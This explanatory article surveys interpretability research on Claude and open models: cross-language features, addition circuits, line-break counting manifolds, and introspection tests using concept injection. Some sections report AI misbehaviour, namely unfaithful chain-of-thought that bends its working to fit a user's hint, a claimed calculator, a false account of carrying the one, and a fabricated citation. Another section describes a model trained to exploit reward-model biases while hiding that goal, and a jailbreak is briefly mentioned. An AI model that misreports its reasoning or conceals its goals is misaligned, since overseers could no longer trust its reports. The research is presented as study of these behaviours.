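Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese to see whether it has a separate mechanism for each language. The three graphs share a central part, in which features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness. Other features track the language of the prompt and select the word to output. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs.

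The team changed each part of the computation separately:

- **Operation:** replacing "antonym" features with "synonym" features made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- **Operand:** replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced the opposite of "hot".
- **Language:** replacing the early features that detect the language changed the language of the answer.

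The new operation and operand features came from English prompts but worked in all three languages, which is good evidence that the model shares them across languages. However, the synonym swap required six times the features' normal activation. The graphs also miss part of the central step, in which "antonym" features turn "small" into "large". These features work partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the original method cannot trace.

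The features active for a paragraph and for its translations overlapped most in the model's middle layers and little in the first and last layers, where the model handles particular words. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

English still seems to be the default output, with language-specific features redirecting the answer when the prompt is in another language. The shared "say large" features often push more strongly towards English words than towards French or Chinese ones, and English quotation-mark features help mainly by suppressing features that would block the English word.

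### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "36+59=" with 95. The graph shows several paths running in parallel, two of which explain most of the answer. None of the steps carries a one, although the model describes that method if a user asks how it added the numbers.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path finds the last digit of the sum. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. A third path of intermediate precision also contributes.

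The lookup stage is needed because a feature is active only when its total input exceeds a threshold. Let g(a, b) be the input a feature receives when the two numbers are a and b. Each number contributes separately, so

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" adds a contribution from each number and activates when the total exceeds a threshold. It would have to activate on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of those totals would also exceed the threshold, and the feature would wrongly activate on it. No feature can compute a general sum directly from the two numbers, so the model needs an intermediate step.

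The team tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The two paths are separable, but 98 may fit this explanation only by coincidence.

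The model also uses the same lookup feature outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that begins at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model works out the year from the volume number. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the team replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

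A sum can also be one step in a longer calculation. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the addition features push the model towards outputting "9", but they also feed the features that produce the correct answer, 27. Other features respond to the type of expression and favour the route to 27.

### From specific harms to refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which release a toxic gas when mixed. To find the general pattern behind refusals, Lindsey and colleagues looked at connections that hold across many prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, activate general "harmful request" features, which activate refusal features. Transcoders trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features, so the team suspects that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects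 them to a general refusal. In a jailbreak that the team traced, the model refused only after it had begun to answer.

### Knowing when a line is full

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the model predicts line breaks in documents with lines of limited width, such as old emails and court rulings. It learns this task from training on such documents and performs it very reliably. People can see when a line is full, but the model receives only a sequence of token numbers, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

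In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the line width is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46, so the model writes the word.

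#### A count on a curve

The team found ten features in early layers that track the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges grow wider as the count rises. About two are active at a time. The features resemble place cells in the brains of mice, which fire when the animal is in a particular location.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 to see what these features have in common. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. The team calls such a curve a feature manifold because the count changes smoothly along it. The ten features are spaced along the curve, and mixing neighbouring features nearly reproduces all 150 averages.

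A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps nearby counts distinct. A straight line would be simpler, but keeping 150 counts distinguishable on it would require very long vectors for the high counts, and normalisation would remove much of the difference in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

Attention heads build this curve together. Several heads in the first layer each attend to the last line break for a different small number of tokens, then spread their attention over recent tokens. Their combined outputs give an estimate based on the number of tokens and the average token length of about four characters, corrected for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

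#### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the line width on a similar curve, at the line-break tokens. "Boundary heads" compare the two by rotating one curve relative to the other. A circle gives a simplified picture of how this works. Suppose the model represents a count c as the point

p(c) = (cos ωc, sin ωc)

and a width w as p(w), where ω sets the spacing of the points. A rotation R through the angle ωδ moves p(c) to p(c + δ), so the match between the rotated count and the width is

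R p(c) · p(w) = cos(ω(w − c − δ))

A head with offset δ matches the width w and the count c best when w − c = δ, that is, when δ characters remain. With a width of 50 and a count of 42, a head with an offset of 8 would match best. The same head works for any width. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking at the boundary.

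A single head may respond similarly with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the model uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

Later layers represent the length of the most likely next word and the number of characters left on the line in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, such a boundary separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from the model expecting the wrong word.

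#### Testing the mechanism

Removing the six-dimensional count subspace made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. In the aluminium example, the team also replaced the activity for the true count with the average activity for other counts. This changed only those six dimensions, but it altered whether the model broke the line.

The team then used the mechanism to design an illusion. In records of software changes, the string "@@" can mark a new place to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt, without changing the line's length, drew those heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. The team tested 180 two-character strings, and most had a moderate effect, usually leaving the line break as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly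 code symbols or delimiters, and strings that distracted the heads more tended to disrupt it more. This supports the mechanism more strongly than another ablation would, because the researchers predicted an error from what they knew of the heads.

The geometric view describes the same activity as the list of features, but more simply. A boundary head's long table of interactions between count features and width features becomes a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail in the feature description a "complexity tax". The curve also explained why one boundary head would not be enough, and the team correctly predicted that there would be others.

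They still needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempt used only probes and failed because they did not know that the model represents the count and the width separately. Features may not always reveal a curve so clearly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that autoencoders often divide a curve among overlapping features, some redundant and some very narrow. A researcher who inspects these features one at a time can miss the curve. In the counting task, by contrast, dictionaries of different sizes all divided the curve in much the same way.

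#### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's reproduction, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026), found similar curves in several families of open models. Probes predicted the count well in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, though the signal peaked at layers 5 and 11, later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three dimensions captured most of the variation, compared with six in Claude. GPT-2 XL predicted only 20 per cent of line breaks correctly, against 64 per cent for the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that training data explains the difference.

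Those results are correlational. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested causation in Llama-3.1-8B. Line-breaking errors rose sharply when they removed the three dimensions that hold the curve, but changed little when they removed three random dimensions. They then trained the model to make its curve closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where lines should break. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

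But when Todd and colleagues copied the improved curve into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Training on the geometry must therefore also have changed something else the model uses to break lines. Both studies focus on the count, so the evidence for the rotating heads still comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

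## Does a model's account of itself match what happens inside it?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. When they traced the answer in that same conversation, they found the usual parallel paths and no carrying. They attribute the mismatch to training, because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to calculate through whatever circuits improved its predictions, so its explanations need not match its calculations.

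### Written reasoning

A mismatch matters more in chain-of-thought reasoning, the working a model writes out before its answer, because people often read it as a record of how the model reached that answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needs the square root of 0.64 in one problem, the graph shows it finding the square root of 64, so the written working is faithful.

Two other problems need the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot compute directly. In one, it writes that it used a calculator. It has none, and the graph shows no sign of a calculation. The model is probably guessing, though the graph may leave out something that influenced the answer, such as a preference for digits that are common in cosines.

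In the other cosine problem, the user says they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step is to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would give 4. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5 lead to 0.8, which the model then writes down as the cosine. Suppressing these features moved the model away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the hint, the cosine working always ended at the answer the user suggested, while the square-root working always ended at the correct one, despite some second-guessing.

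Varying the hint gives the more convincing evidence because it does not depend on the transcoder. The results also fit purely behavioural experiments described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in which models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Unlike those experiments, the graph shows how the hint led to the false step, but it does not explain why the model attended to the hint, because the method freezes attention. The researchers also had a clear guess beforehand about what they would find.

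### Knowing whether it knows

When a model says "I don't know", it is also making a statement about itself, and here the attribution graphs do show a circuit behind the statement. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asks the same thing in a dialogue, it apologises and says it has no record of such a person.

The difference comes from "can't answer" features, which are on by default because features that respond to any dialogue between a user and an assistant activate them. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, so the model answers. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport,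 in some cases chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes made it express uncertainty. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be very strong, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

This circuit accounts for a false citation. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. It said it could not name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of the research team. Karpathy's name weakly activates the "known answer" features, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. The circuit seems to respond to how familiar a name is, which is a useful rule of thumb but doesn't check whether the model can recall the particular fact.

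### A goal the model was trained to hide

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to please reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, by exploiting their biases. The model learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional study. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit some of the biases, and it began to exploit others that it had only read about. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it keeps its goal secret when asked.

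Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, fires almost only on discussions of the fictional study. They tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature fired on all 100 in dialogue format, but without that format it fired on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Training appears to have tied the biases to the assistant character, whatever the conversation is about.

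The model had only read about some of the biases, including a preference for poems followed by a rhyming verse about the poem. In one example, suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this extra verse from about 48 per cent to about 12 per cent. In another, after the model had listed some law schools, 42 per cent of sampled endings told the user to call 911 and 56 per cent urged the user to vote. Suppressing these features cut the figures to 6 per cent and zero. Marks and colleagues had trained the model directly to recommend chocolate in recipes. In that case the general goal played a smaller part, and most of the push towards chocolate came from ordinary recipe features.

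The graphs thus revealed a motive that the model's own answers would not have. But the researchers already knew the motive and had included the fictional documents in the transcoder's training data. Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating the method's readiness for safety audits. They see "a very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters, so an audit that found nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

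### Testing for introspection

These cases show that a model's self-reports can be false, but not whether any of them depend on its internal state. Testing that requires changing the state and checking whether the report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which the Thread first published in October 2025, takes this approach.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that the description would change if the state were different. The state must influence the description internally, so a model that notices its own obsession by rereading what it has written does not count. The description must also come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model internally represents being in that state. If a researcher stimulates a model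 until it says "I am thinking about love", the model may simply have had an impulse to say "love", without representing that it was thinking about it. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence on this last criterion.

The main technique is concept injection. To get a vector for a word c, Lindsey recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about c" and subtracted the average over 100 other words:

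v(c) = a(c) − ā

The injection then adds this vector to the residual stream h at one layer, with strength α:

h′ = h + α v(c)

The model is told that a researcher can plant "thoughts" in its neural activity and will do so on half of the trials. It is then asked whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before the question and continues through the answer. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before or while naming it, and names it correctly.

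Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so guessing is unlikely to explain the successes.

Lindsey also tested whether an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Yes answers did not increase on 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. Another test checked whether a model claims to detect a thought just as an excuse to mention the word. The prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials. When Lindsey left out the prompt's explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers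 suggested introspection.

Among the other Claude models, success was not closely related to general capability. Some did better in versions trained to avoid refusals, although several of those versions also gave many false alarms. None of the base models did better than chance. Differences in training may therefore hide or reveal the ability, so it is hard to tell how much of Opus 4 and 4.1's advantage comes from greater general capability.

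### Injected thoughts, unintended words and control

Lindsey next tested whether models confuse an injected concept with text they have read. He gave the model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, at the positions of the sentence's tokens. One prompt asked the model to repeat the sentence, and another asked what word came to mind as it read. All the models did well above chance on the two tasks combined, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. This is weaker evidence of introspection, because an impulse to say "bread" is enough to answer the second prompt. Different attention heads could retrieve the text and the concept.

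In another experiment, which did not ask the model to look inward, Lindsey inserted a random word as the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model apologised and called the word an accident. But if Lindsey injected the concept of that word at the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and in the examples shown it made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the concept after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activity to judge whether it intended a word. Injection worked best just over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers, earlier than in the other tests, so this is probably a separate mechanism. Lindsey suggests it may resemble the concordance heads that check whether a banana is yellow.

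The last experiment tested whether the model could control its internal activity. The model had to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and Lindsey measured how closely its activity matched the vector for aquariums. The match was stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to, but it was above the baseline in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the extra activity faded by the final layer, so it hardly affected the output. Every model tested showed the basic effect, but it may not require introspection, since a model could use the same machinery that lets it write about a topic on request.

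### Introspection or anomaly detection?

A model could pass the injection test by detecting only that something is off. Lindsey raises this possibility, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make it an objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They agree that the test requires access to the model's internal state, since the prompt is the same with or without an injection. But they also require "second-order" computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activity grew too large would detect injections without any second-order computation.

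A follow-up to Lindsey's experiment adds a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, but the experimenters leave its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's result on the original task, but also reported injected thoughts in the gaslight condition. When the models were also given the option of naming the prompt as the cause, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

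This is good evidence that a model can pass the original test without recognising an injection as such. Singh and colleagues say it does not show that the models lack introspection, because a system might monitor its states without knowing what caused them. They also had no access to the Claude models. Lindsey's experiment with text and injected thoughts does not establish whether Claude recognises injections as such either, since its prompts never ask the model to say where a concept came from.

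In small models, the apparent detection of injected thoughts has a simpler explanation, which is a general bias towards "Yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection made "Yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about a fact whose correct answer is no. The paper notes that this explanation may not apply to a model as large as Claude Opus 4, and Lindsey's results on control questions suggest that it does not.

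*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids that bias by asking models where a concept was injected. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the correct position out of ten more often than the 10 per cent expected by chance. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. But the researchers first selected the concepts that worked best for each model, so the result shows that models can locate an injected concept but not how often they do.

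### Noticing a thought without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 per cent, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials each. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

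If the models had partial access to what was injected, their wrong guesses should tend to resemble the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that they did not. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. They conclude that a model first detects something unusual, and that continued injection then pushes it towards the right word. Claude's 20 per cent requires both steps, so it does not measure detection alone. Lindsey also considers detection the interesting part, because an injected concept tends to appear in a model's output anyway.

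The controls also show that the wording of the question matters. At one layer and strength where detection looked genuine, Qwen claimed in 29 per cent of answers to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either, so some real detection remains, but a yes from an injected model is weak evidence by itself.

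### The circuit behind detection

Macar, Lindsey and others studied how open models detect a concept injected into their activations in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found "gate" features that push the model to answer "No" by default when asked whether it detects an injection. An injection activates a very large number of other features, which each give weak evidence of a disturbance and together suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the top gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into a run without an injection, the model reported one up to 25 per cent of the time. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

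The arrangement resembles the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where contrary evidence also suppresses a default refusal. As the critics suspected, the arrangement is a kind of anomaly detector, but a fairly complex one. Detection depends heavily on the injected concept. Gemma detected "trees" in 97 per cent of trials and "monuments" in none.

The base version of Gemma reported injections about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not anything had been injected. To find out when the ability appears, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with public versions from each stage of training. Training it to imitate example responses did not help. After direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two responses, false alarms fell to nearly zero and the model still detected some injections. When the researchers repeated this training with the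 preferences shuffled, the benefit almost disappeared, so it seems to come from the contrast between better and worse responses. None of this training concerned injected thoughts, and it is unclear why it should produce a way to detect them.

Ordinary tests may also understate the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activity that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers that weaken before the model produces its answer.

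All of this concerns a state that never occurs in normal use. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing whether a self-report shares computational structure with the decision it describes, which could also be done for ordinary self-reports. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one would probably fail that test.

### What the results imply about consciousness

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, from access consciousness, the information available to a system for reasoning, report and deliberate choice. The results are arguably evidence for a form of access consciousness, but Lindsey writes that they do not directly address subjective experience. The paper does not claim that Claude is conscious, and Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about AI consciousness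 from the results.

Theories of consciousness differ on how much introspection matters. It may be irrelevant under theories that tie consciousness to a biological substrate. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. On that view, the crucial evidence would concern Lindsey's fourth criterion, which the experiments test only indirectly.
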